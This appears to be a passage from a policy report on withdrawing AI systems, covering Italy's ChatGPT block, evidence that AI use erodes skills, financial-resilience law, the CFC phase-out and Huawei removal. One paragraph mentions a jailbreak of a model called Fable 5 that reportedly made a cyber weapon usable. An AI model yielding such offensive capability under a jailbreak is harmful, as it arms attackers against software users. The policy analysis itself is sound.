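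Evasion was much easier in Italy. The block applied to one country, so people could get round it with a virtual private network, or VPN, which makes a computer appear to be in another country. On Monday 3 April, Italian interest in VPNs, measured on a 100-point scale of Google searches, was 52 points higher than Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated it would have been without the block. They also found that use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals a user's location, was about 9% higher over the week. Some people who searched for a VPN may not have used one, and many employers forbid them on work computers. Still, some of the Italians in the study probably never lost access to ChatGPT, which would make the measured effects smaller than those of a block that nobody could evade.

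Users could not get around the American shutdown with a VPN, because Anthropic was not serving Fable 5 in any country. If it had kept the model running for Americans, foreigners could have disguised their location or asked an American to pass on the answers. Shutting out everyone made the ban on foreigners far harder to evade than the Italian block had been. A government that wants to strictly ban some users may therefore have to accept that others lose access too.

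But that secures only one model, and others may have the ability that worried the government. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak had made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic tested other models and found that several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. If those tests are right, a foreign attacker could have used another model to do what Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5, without evading the order.

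## Whether people and organisations can still work when AI is taken away

After a capability removal, people could not switch to another AI model, unlike most of those who lost ChatGPT or Fable 5. They could do the work themselves only if they had learned how and had not forgotten, and an organisation would need enough such people. Most of the evidence on skill comes from studies that exposed people to AI for between ten minutes and a few months, which is short compared with a career.

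### People who learn with AI and then lose it

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied maths pupils who practised with AI and then had to manage without it. The randomised trial took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. It covered nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised with a GPT-4 tutor that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used a version that was instructed to protect their learning and gave hints instead of answers.

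According to the abstract of an earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, pupils with the ordinary tutor did 48% better during practice than pupils without AI, and those with the hint-giving tutor did 127% better. When the AI was taken away, pupils who had used the ordinary tutor did 17% worse than those who had never had an AI tutor. The hint-giving tutor did much less harm, and possibly none.

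In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar gap among adults who could already program. They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used. Half worked without AI, and half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group had finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

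The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding and fixing errors. That complicates a phase-out, because engineers who lost their AI tools would have to debug a great deal of AI-written code themselves.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had one. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the four engineers who left all the coding to the AI averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own methods, so the better scorers may have been more curious. They also took the quiz straight after the task, so it didn't measure what they would remember a month later. But Anthropic sells a coding assistant, so it had no obvious interest in finding that such tools get in the way of learning.

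Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) removed the AI without warning in a larger set of trials, three experiments with 1,222 people, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first, American adults worked through 15 fraction problems, and one group could use GPT-5 for only the first 12. That group solved 57% of the last three problems, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74%. The AI group also skipped more problems, 20% against 11%.

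Part of that gap came from a flaw in the design. Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass that test if they had AI. The second experiment tested people before anyone had AI, and the gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%). This is therefore the better estimate of how about ten minutes with AI affected people's results on fractions. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, showed the same general pattern.

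In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mostly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. The groups had similar scores at the start, but again they chose how to use the AI. Participants were also paid the same however well they did, so they had little reason to persist, and a clerk with a pile of letters to answer would have more. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar experiment with logic puzzles, in which people asked for help more often when they had to give up less to get it, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone.

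All these trials compare people who did the practice themselves with people who let AI do some of it. They are good evidence that AI can stop people from gaining a skill, but they provide little evidence about whether people lose skills they already have. In a phase-out, this finding matters most for recent recruits. A firm that has trained new staff with AI for several years may have employees who never learned to do the job without it, even if it has kept all its staff.

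Nobody knows how common such firms are. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale. Controlled studies can measure learning but are small, while usage data from AI products cover huge numbers of people but record only what they produce with the AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tries to avoid both problems by using the public records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website. Between 2018 and 2025, users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, but not if they were linked to the teams in two elite programming contests. Those contests may select people who use AI to increase their practice rather than reduce it. Slower learners may also have turned to AI because they were struggling.

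### Skills that people already had

Doctors who perform colonoscopies offer the best evidence on whether experienced workers lose a skill. They look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one.

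*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the introduction, the centres used AI on some days and not on others. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true drop could be small or very large.

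The study compared two periods rather than randomising doctors to work with or without AI, and other things changed between those periods. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but this adjustment could not correct for a busier clinic. The centres with the highest initial rates saw the largest falls, which could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

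Loss of skill alone does not easily explain another result. In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies they did with AI, which is also below the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues think trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI, because the doctors in them do worse than usual on the days without it. But AI should have made up for at least some loss of attention. The lower rates both with and without AI suggest that the patients or the working conditions had also changed.

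A newer trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' rate after AI was close to their rate before it.

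Both results can be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and may have got used to waiting for its prompts, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. The Norwegian design is also closer to a phase-out, in which the AI would be off every day.

But the Norwegian trial was not randomised either, and it was too small to rule out a moderate loss. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall of about five percentage points. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and the whole group had gained more than a year of experience by then, which could have hidden some loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small Polish study of six doctors,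 instead found that those who had trained with AI did better on later measures of quality.

There is very little direct evidence from other parts of medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one direct study of doctors' skill after exposure to AI, the Polish colonoscopy study. Doctors with years of practice probably keep most of their skill through some months of working with AI, but nobody has tested what happens after ten years.

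### Developers who did not want to work without AI

People may also refuse to work without AI even if they still can. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up programming. From August 2025 it paid 57 experienced developers to work on their own open-source projects. The developers proposed tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

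Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Others refused to take part, and one participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off.

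This is evidence that the developers were unwilling to work without AI, not that they had lost the skill to do so. They had a median of ten years' experience, and they had good reason to be reluctant: one described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. In METR's earlier study, in the first half of 2025, AI had made developers 19% slower. For the ten people who took part in both studies, METR estimated in the later one that tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. The true benefit was probably larger, because developers had withheld the tasks on which AI would have helped most.

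An employer can require developers to work without AI, which a research group can't do. But if only one firm gave up AI, its best developers could leave for a competitor that still used it. Removing AI from every firm would prevent this, but work would still be slower.

### A model in which skill collapses

None of these studies lasted long enough to show how years of reliance on AI would affect people. Park, Kim and Han (2026) try to work this out with a mathematical model in *The enrichment paradox*, so their results are calculated from assumptions rather than measured in people.

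The model follows two quantities, each between 0 and 1. *H* is human skill, and *D* is the share of the work that people delegate to AI. Skill changes according to this equation:

Change in *H* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

The first part describes learning. People learn at a speed set by α, but only from the work they still do themselves, which is 1 − *D*. This part includes *H* because people learn faster if they already know something. The small number ε, normally 0.01, represents the ability to teach people who start with no knowledge. The second part describes forgetting, which happens at a speed set by β and increases with delegation.

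In a second equation, people hand over more work when the AI's ability, *K*, exceeds their own, and when others around them are doing the same. Delegation reduces their skill, which widens the gap and gives them a reason to delegate more.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people with these rules and raised the AI's ability, *K*, step by step. Average skill stayed above 0.80 while *K* was below 0.80, but settled at 0.59 when *K* was 0.85 and at 0.16 when *K* was 0.90. The threshold for this sharp drop stayed between 0.82 and 0.92 when they varied the other settings.

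Recovery is slower than loss because learning depends on existing skill. If the AI is gone and *D* is zero, people with a skill of 0.5 improve at a rate of about 0.26α, but people who have lost all their skill improve at only 0.01α, roughly 25 times more slowly. People forget fastest, however, when their skill is highest.

Park and colleagues conclude that a society that had delegated a skill for a decade could need centuries of practice to regain it. That estimate is much less certain than the general point that recovery is slow. Learning in the model speeds up as soon as people regain a little skill, so the slow start does not last. In their test, recovery took only 2.8 times as long when ε was 25 times smaller. The number of years would depend heavily on α, which they estimate from national maths scores. Those scores are a poor guide to how fast an adult could relearn a job, especially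 with help from a colleague who still remembers it.

They also tested a rule that people must do a fixed share of their work without AI. With the AI's ability at 0.90, the simulated skill levels were:

| Share of work that people must do without AI | Skill in the model (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

One AI-free day a week preserves 92% more skill than no rule at all, as Park and colleagues emphasise, but it still leaves people with less than a third of full skill. Only the 40% rule lifts them above 0.5, the level Park and colleagues treat as resilient. Occasional breakdowns also help, because people have to do the work themselves. In a related simulation, skill rose from 0.127 to 0.346 when the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time.

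The evidence behind the model is weak. Park and colleagues set the speed of forgetting using a single result from each of four fields. One was the Polish colonoscopy study, whose fall in detection they treat as a real loss of skill. They also fitted the model to school maths scores in 15 countries, with internet use as a proxy for delegation, but many other things affected schools between 2003 and 2022. They accept that the threshold is a hypothesis and that nobody has observed it. GPT-4 scored 0.86 in March 2023 on their measure, which compares AI with experts on standard tests. If the threshold is real, professions that have used such models heavily since then should soon show a steep loss of skill.

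The case for some AI-free practice does not depend on the exact numbers. The US Federal Aviation Administration already recommends that airline pilots fly by hand during quiet parts of a flight. Judging by the model, a token amount of practice, such as one afternoon a month, would achieve little.

### What European law asks of a bank

Some organisations already have a legal duty to plan for the loss of a supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers information technology in general, and *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) explains that this includes AI systems that support a financial service.

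Article 28 of the act requires an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. The strategy must allow for the supplier's failure, a decline in service quality, and the end of the contract. The bank must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or giving its customers a worse service. It needs a written exit plan that it tests adequately and reviews periodically. It must also identify alternatives, plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house, and have a way to keep operating in the meantime. Article 30 requires the contract to include a transition period during which the old supplier keeps providing the service.

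A bank that did all this would be much better prepared than the Pentagon was when it had only Claude on its classified networks. But a transition period in a contract would not have helped when Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 within hours. The act also allows a bank to name another AI supplier as its alternative, so a bank could fully meet the duty by planning to switch providers and still have no way to do the work without AI.

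British rules focus on the service instead of the contract. A financial firm must decide how much disruption to each important service is tolerable, then show that it could stay within that limit in a severe but plausible emergency. Shelby objects that firms usually express the limit as a length of time, while an AI model can keep answering promptly as its answers get worse. A bank whose model slowly became bad at judging loans would record no outage. It would need to check the quality of the model's decisions and decide beforehand how bad they must be before staff take over.

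### A fallback that exists only on paper

Shelby's central claim is that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". Firms often say that people will take over if the AI fails. This is true only if the firm still employs those people, they can do the work without the AI, and they do it often enough to stay competent.

One of Shelby's examples is a financial firm that uses an AI assistant to answer customers' questions but keeps a staffed contact centre. If the assistant fails, customers wait longer but still get answers. The danger is that, after the assistant has worked well for a year, the firm starts cutting the contact centre to save money. Each cut looks harmless while the assistant handles the calls, but eventually the centre can no longer cope without it.

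*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes the same process across whole industries. Managers see that output has held up and conclude that AI has replaced the skill behind it. They hire fewer beginners, so fewer people learn the job, and nobody notices the loss until something breaks. Neither Shelby nor Rohde offers data on how many firms are in this position. The international survey of executives suggests that few firms had reached it through redundancies by 2025, but it did not cover whether staff could still do the work without AI.

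Suppose an insurer's claims office uses AI to handle 300 claims a day. It still has the manual procedure on file, but the people who used it have left. The six remaining employees check the AI's decisions, and none of them has ever settled a claim from start to finish.

An experienced handler used to need half an hour for each claim, so 300 claims a day took 20 people working seven and a half hours each. If the AI fails and the six employees need an hour per claim while they learn, they will settle 45 a day. The backlog will grow by 255 claims a day and reach 2,550 after two working weeks. The folder hardly matters in an outage of a single morning, because the office can catch up when the AI returns, and it is close to useless in an outage of a month.

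AI-free practice alone would not solve the problem, because the office has lost staff as well as skill. Even if all six became as fast as the old handlers, they would settle only 90 claims a day.

The insurer would do better to have staff settle a fifth of the claims by hand all the time. That is 60 claims a day, or the work of four people. If it spread this work among 20 employees, each would spend one day a week on claims and the rest of the week on another job. When the AI failed, the insurer could move all 20 to claims and handle the full 300 a day, though their other work would stop. In this example, a real fallback would cost roughly four salaries for work that the AI could do.

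Regular practice would also reveal faults that nobody notices when reading the folder, such as a form that no longer exists or a database that staff have no permission to open. Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025), in *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, recommend rehearsing periods when the AI is unavailable. They also suggest giving less experienced workers occasional tasks without it, to find out whether the AI is helping them learn or hiding a loss of skill. The proposals are sensible, but Liu and colleagues have not tested them in a workplace.

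If claims handling counts as a critical function and the AI comes from an outside supplier, the procedure in the folder would not satisfy DORA, because nobody has tested it. The insurer could fix this by paying the four salaries, or it could connect a second AI model, test the switch once a year and keep its staff of six. The second model would probably be cheaper and would work well if the first supplier failed. But if a government removed both models, the six employees would have to handle 300 claims a day with a procedure they had never used.

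## Ozone-depleting chemicals: a ban timed to the arrival of substitutes

Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments ended nearly all production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, foams, solvents and asthma inhalers. Buyers could not switch to another supplier, as the Pentagon did with AI models, because the limits eventually covered every country. The treaty is therefore a closer parallel to capability removal than anything governments have yet done to an AI model. But people kept their refrigeration because other chemicals replaced CFCs.

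### What CFCs did

General Motors developed CFCs in its laboratories in the 1920s. A refrigerator cools food by evaporating a liquid inside the cabinet, which absorbs heat, and then compressing the vapour so that it releases the heat outside. CFCs worked well as the liquid, cost little and were not toxic. Manufacturers later used them to propel the contents of spray cans, blow the bubbles in insulating foam and clean electronic parts. In asthma inhalers, they pushed a measured dose of medicine into the patient's lungs. World production in 1985 was 2.28 billion pounds, or about a million tonnes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*.

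A sudden end to production would have done real damage. Owners of refrigerators and air conditioners needed fresh CFCs to replace what leaked, and a food warehouse could seldom switch its cooling plant to a different fluid without altering the equipment. In 1975 a spokesman for DuPont, the largest producer, said that industries tied to CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed over 200,000 Americans (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). DuPont was fighting regulation at the time, so it had an interest in a high figure.

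In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. A single chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules because the reaction does not use it up. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, about six months before researchers firmly tied the hole to CFCs.

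### How a 50% cut became a ban

The original treaty did not ban CFCs. Its text, in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), told developed countries to freeze production and consumption at 1986 levels, and later to cut them by 20% and then 50%. Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports. To work out its total, a government multiplied the tonnage of each CFC by its ozone-depleting potential, a measure of how much damage a tonne does:

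Calculated level = (tonnes of first CFC × its potential) + (tonnes of second CFC × its potential) + …

The limit applied to this total, so a country could cut the easiest uses first. It could stop using CFCs in spray cans, where a hand pump often worked instead, and leave refrigerators until later.

The treaty's member countries then brought the dates forward twice. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that administers the treaty, published the London cuts in *Annex I* (1990) and the schedules now in force in *Annex A*.

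| Schedule | Freeze | Cuts from the base level | Complete ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | July 1989 | 20% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 | None |
| London, 1990 | July 1989 | 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997 | 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | July 1989 | 75% from 1994 | 1996 |
| Developing countries | July 1999 | 50% from 2005, 85% from 2007 | 2010 |

The base level is 1986 for developed countries and the average of 1995 to 1997 for developing ones.

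The parties could move this fast because the 1987 text included a procedure for changing the limits. From 1990 they had to review the limits at least every four years, with advice from panels of scientific, technical and economic experts. If they could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that also accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption could tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty. The decision then bound all parties, including those that had voted against it. A larger majority could also have cancelled the 50% cut if it had proved too hard. Governments therefore set dates that industry thought it could meet and moved them when the panels reported progress, so they did not have to guess in 1987 when every substitute would be ready.

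Staying outside the treaty was expensive, because members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of its entry into force. Nearly 200 countries have joined, and none has withdrawn, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026).

### More time and money for developing countries

In 1990 industrialised countries used more than 80% of the world's CFCs, but consumption was growing quickly elsewhere. The treaty gave developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person an extra ten years to comply. At the London meeting richer countries agreed to set up what became the Multilateral Fund, to help developing countries pay for the change.

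According to C2ES (2015), an American climate policy institute, the fund paid developing countries that closed their CFC factories for lost revenue and for retiring the plants early. Each country could spend the money as it chose, so long as production stopped on schedule. China put some of it into a new factory for HFC-134a, one of the main substitutes.

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5* states that developing countries' ability to comply depends on this money and on access to the new technology. A country that had taken every practicable step could notify the other parties that it could not meet a limit because the help was inadequate. The parties had to consider its case at their next meeting and could not begin non-compliance proceedings in the meantime. The treaty kept fixed dates for poorer countries but came fairly close to making the phase-out wait for substitutes.

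### Asthma inhalers

The 1996 ban allowed exemptions for essential uses. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*, which the parties adopted in 1992, a use is essential only if it has no technically and economically feasible alternative and is either necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society. Even then, a country may make new CFCs only if it has done what it reasonably can to reduce the use and cannot get enough from stockpiles or recycling.

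Governments had to apply for an exemption at least nine months before the meeting that would decide on it. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, a body of outside experts, then recommended how much to allow and for how long. It also advised on how to get an alternative ready sooner, and its later reports considered which exemptions should end. Kirsten Davies's exemptions for Claude at the Pentagon also required that there be no viable alternative, but a single official judged those requests.

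Inhalers met the test in 1996. To replace the CFC propellant, manufacturers had to reformulate the medicine, redesign the valve so that it still gave the right dose, and show regulators that the new inhaler was safe. Most chose HFC-134a, which carmakers had already chosen for air conditioning. The first inhalers with the new propellant went on sale in the mid-1990s, and the United States stopped sales of CFC inhalers for albuterol, the most common quick-relief drug, at the end of 2008.

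In 2013 the parties were still ruling on requests to make CFCs for inhalers in 2014, eighteen years after the general ban in developed countries. The last exemptions ended soon afterwards. These exemptions kept patients supplied, but switching to CFC-free inhalers still cost some patients money. In the United States, cheap generic inhalers disappeared along with the CFCs, and the new ones were under patent.

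### Substitutes with end dates of their own

Many of the first replacements also damaged the ozone layer, though much less. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) contain hydrogen, which makes most of them break down before they reach the stratosphere. DuPont said one of them, HCFC-123, had less than 2% of the ozone-depleting potential of CFC-12, a common refrigerant. The company planned to meet as much as 40% of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs.

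Environmental groups wanted to ban many of these chemicals too. DuPont told Congress in 1990 that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment in them and might leave customers using CFCs for longer. The argument was self-interested but reasonable, since a company will hesitate to build a factory for a product that may soon be illegal. The parties responded by setting distant end dates. The Copenhagen amendment gave developed countries until 2030, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, and developing countries later received a date of 2040. The parties have since made both dates ten years earlier.

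Developing countries froze HCFC use in 2013 and had to cut it by 10% by 2015, 35% by 2020 and 67.5% by 2025. After the 2030 ban, they may still use a small amount for ten years, mainly to service existing equipment.

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) such as HFC-134a, the next generation of substitutes, contain no chlorine but are powerful greenhouse gases. They also have a timetable, under which most developing countries had to freeze HFC use in 2024 and must cut it by 80% by 2045. The parties accepted imperfect replacements to remove CFCs sooner, and have spent decades removing those replacements.

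### Whether the substitutes or the ban came first

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, believed the treaty pushed industry to do things that had seemed impossible two years earlier. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued instead that American manufacturers had already begun moving to alternatives and so stood to gain from a treaty. DuPont's records support parts of both accounts.

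DuPont began looking for substitutes in the mid-1970s. Pielke notes in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that the company identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. He concludes that technology made political action possible, and vice versa. In a 1986 position statement, DuPont said that its research up to 1980 had found several compounds that were acceptably safe and had the right physical properties for some, but not all, uses of CFCs.

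The company then cut back the research. In 1982 and 1983 the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimates of future ozone loss, and the Reagan administration was reluctant to make new rules. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, said the reason was that customers would not pay more for a substitute while they could still buy CFCs. A campaigners' case study, *Du Pont*, says the company stopped because it knew the political pressure had gone. These explanations fit together, because a more expensive substitute could sell only if governments restricted CFCs, and in the early 1980s few people expected them to.

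After the discovery of the ozone hole, restrictions looked likely again. In September 1986 DuPont backed an international limit. It said that, with the right incentives, it could introduce alternatives in volume in about five years, the time needed for toxicity tests, new factories and changes to customers' equipment.

It also had a commercial motive. Maxwell and Briscoe explain that CFCs had become a low-margin business with too many factories, while the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and few rivals could make them. Customers could afford the increase because the chemical was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. They mostly wanted a transition slow enough to keep their existing equipment usable.

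The substitutes were far from ready when the treaty was signed. In March 1988, when DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether, it and its rival Allied-Signal expected safety tests on the main candidates to take at least five more years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. DuPont had recently abandoned a promising solvent partway through a two-year test because it was highly toxic to laboratory animals. The company launched its first HFC refrigerants in 1991 and was making eight blends by the end of 1994, according to the trade publication ACHR News. It continued to make CFCs, so customers had a supply while they changed over.

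Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested whether the treaty increased research across the whole field. She compared the number of US patents and scientific articles mentioning any of 14 leading candidates to replace CFCs with the number mentioning other industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection with ozone. Kreitmeir and Raschky used the same method, difference-in-differences, to study Italy's block on ChatGPT. Patents rose by about 400% and articles by about 500% relative to the period before the treaty. A second method, which builds a closer comparison group from a weighted mix of the other chemicals, gave smaller increases of about 135% and 180%.

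Patenting climbed gradually, which Dugoua takes as evidence that firms had not made their discoveries earlier and kept them secret until the treaty created a market. If they had, she argues, they would have filed a burst of patents in 1987 or 1988. The rise was also similar for chemicals that consumers never saw, which makes public pressure an unlikely cause. Her study can't completely separate the effect of the treaty from that of the new evidence about the ozone hole, because both gave companies reason to expect tighter rules. Patents also measure effort rather than finished products. But the size and timing of the increase make it hard to believe that industry had already solved the problem.

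Some users found replacements that the chemical companies had not planned for. Electronics firms used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, and DuPont was working on a new solvent for them. Rather than wait for it, many switched to water-based cleaning or changed the manufacturing process so that the boards no longer needed cleaning. An environmental manager at one firm told Maxwell and Briscoe that "the writing was on the wall" and that the firm preferred to move at its own pace.

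Most of the substitute chemicals seem to have existed before the treaty, but most of the products came later. DuPont had known about HFC-134a for a decade without selling it as a refrigerant, and the remaining work became worth paying for only when there was a credible limit on CFCs. This is good evidence that a binding date can produce a replacement when researchers already have promising candidates, but much weaker evidence that it can do so when nobody knows where to start.

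Industry forecasts were a poor guide to how fast the phase-out could go. In January 1990 DuPont told Congress that a ban from July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy group's database of failed industry predictions. By 1991 DuPont had substitutes to sell and its executives were urging the US government to speed up, so its advice followed its interests both times. The US ended production at the end of 1995.

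### The CFC-11 that should not have been there

Worldwide production of the chemicals under the treaty fell from more than 1.8 million tonnes in 1987 to about 45,000 tonnes in 2010, according to the UN Environment Programme. But in 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used mainly to make foam, had been rising since about 2012, even though countries were reporting almost no production.

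Some emissions were expected because old foam and refrigerators leak CFCs for decades, as *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* explains. But with hardly any new supply, those leaks should have shrunk, so a lasting rise suggested that someone was making the chemical again.

To find the source, scientists studied air samples from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan and used weather models to trace where the air had come from. Eastern China accounted for around 60% of the global increase, according to *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*. High levels of carbon tetrachloride, an ingredient of CFC-11, suggested that factories there were producing CFC-11 as well as using it. Chinese authorities inspected foam manufacturers and closed illegal plants. Global emissions had fallen sharply by 2019, but the cheating had gone on for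 about six years before anyone outside reported it.

Other leaks have been harder to stop. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimates from about 12,000 air samples that eastern China still released 7,600 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride a year, more than a decade after the ban on uses that let it escape into the air. The treaty allows factories to use carbon tetrachloride as a raw material for other chemicals, so some of these emissions may come from lawful production. Such an exemption makes cheating harder to prove, because an inspector who finds the chemical must also establish how the factory uses it.

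### How far the comparison with AI goes

Fewer than six large companies dominated CFC production, and a handful of developers make the strongest AI models, so in both cases a government can achieve much of a phase-out by dealing with a few firms. The electronics manufacturers also changed their own methods instead of waiting for their suppliers to offer something new, much as a sensible AI customer might if it believed that advanced AI would be withdrawn on a set date.

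A ban on producing CFCs gradually puts existing equipment out of use, because the equipment leaks and needs refilling, but a copy of an AI model's weights is not used up. Air samples taken in one country also revealed illegal CFC-11 from another. A model running in a private data centre leaves no such trace, so verifying a limit on AI would need other methods.

A greater difference is the work the replacement has to do. A new refrigerant had to cool at the right temperature and pressure without poisoning people or damaging the equipment, and a laboratory could test for all of this. General-purpose AI drafts letters, writes software and sorts intelligence, and each task may need a different tool or a different set of trained people to replace it. An insurer that had let its claims handlers go would have to recruit and train new ones, which is harder than buying a new chemical.

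AI developers would also have less reason to cooperate than DuPont had. DuPont could stop selling CFCs and sell the substitutes at a higher price, but an AI company that switched off its models would have no comparable way to profit from the people who replaced them. Its position would be closer to DuPont's if a government banned only one dangerous type of model and let the company sell a safer one.

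## Removing Huawei equipment from telephone networks

In 2020 Britain and the United States both decided to remove equipment made by Huawei, a Chinese company, from their telephone networks. Britain's last deadline is the end of 2027, and by June 2026 American carriers had finished fewer than half of their projects. Both programmes were provider switches, because other manufacturers already sold equipment that did the same job. Neither country had to wait for someone to develop a substitute, as users of CFCs did. The programmes have taken years because the old equipment was spread over thousands of sites and had to keep carrying calls until crews installed its replacement.

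### Why carriers bought it and governments wanted it out

In 2012 a US congressional committee warned that equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer, threatened American networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, according to the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026). In Britain, BT, Vodafone and Three launched their 5G networks with some Huawei equipment (IET, *Operators must stop installing Huawei 5G kit from next September*).

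Buyers also had few alternatives to Huawei. In his *2020 Statement on Huawei* to the House of Commons, Oliver Dowden (2020), the British minister responsible, said that countries had become "dangerously reliant on too few vendors". He said that only one supplier besides Huawei was large enough for full-fibre broadband.

The BBC's *Huawei 5G kit must be removed from UK by 2027* reported that the US government considers Huawei a threat to national security, which the company denies. Britain had classed Huawei as a high-risk vendor, a label much like the one the Pentagon later gave Anthropic, but in January 2020 it still let operators use Huawei equipment outside the network core, the central part that directs calls and data. In May, new American sanctions restricted Huawei's use of US technology in its products. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then advised that it could no longer be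 confident about the security of Huawei's future equipment. The stated reason for the British ban was the damage to Huawei's supply chain, not a discovery of spying, though the IET also mentions pressure from Britain's intelligence allies.

### Britain stopped the buying first

Dowden announced the ban in July 2020. Operators could not buy Huawei's 5G equipment after 31 December 2020 and had to remove everything they already had from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. BT and Vodafone had said removal would take at least five years, according to ITPro's *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn*, and the government gave them more than seven. Dowden argued that a shorter timetable would raise the risk of disruption to mobile networks.

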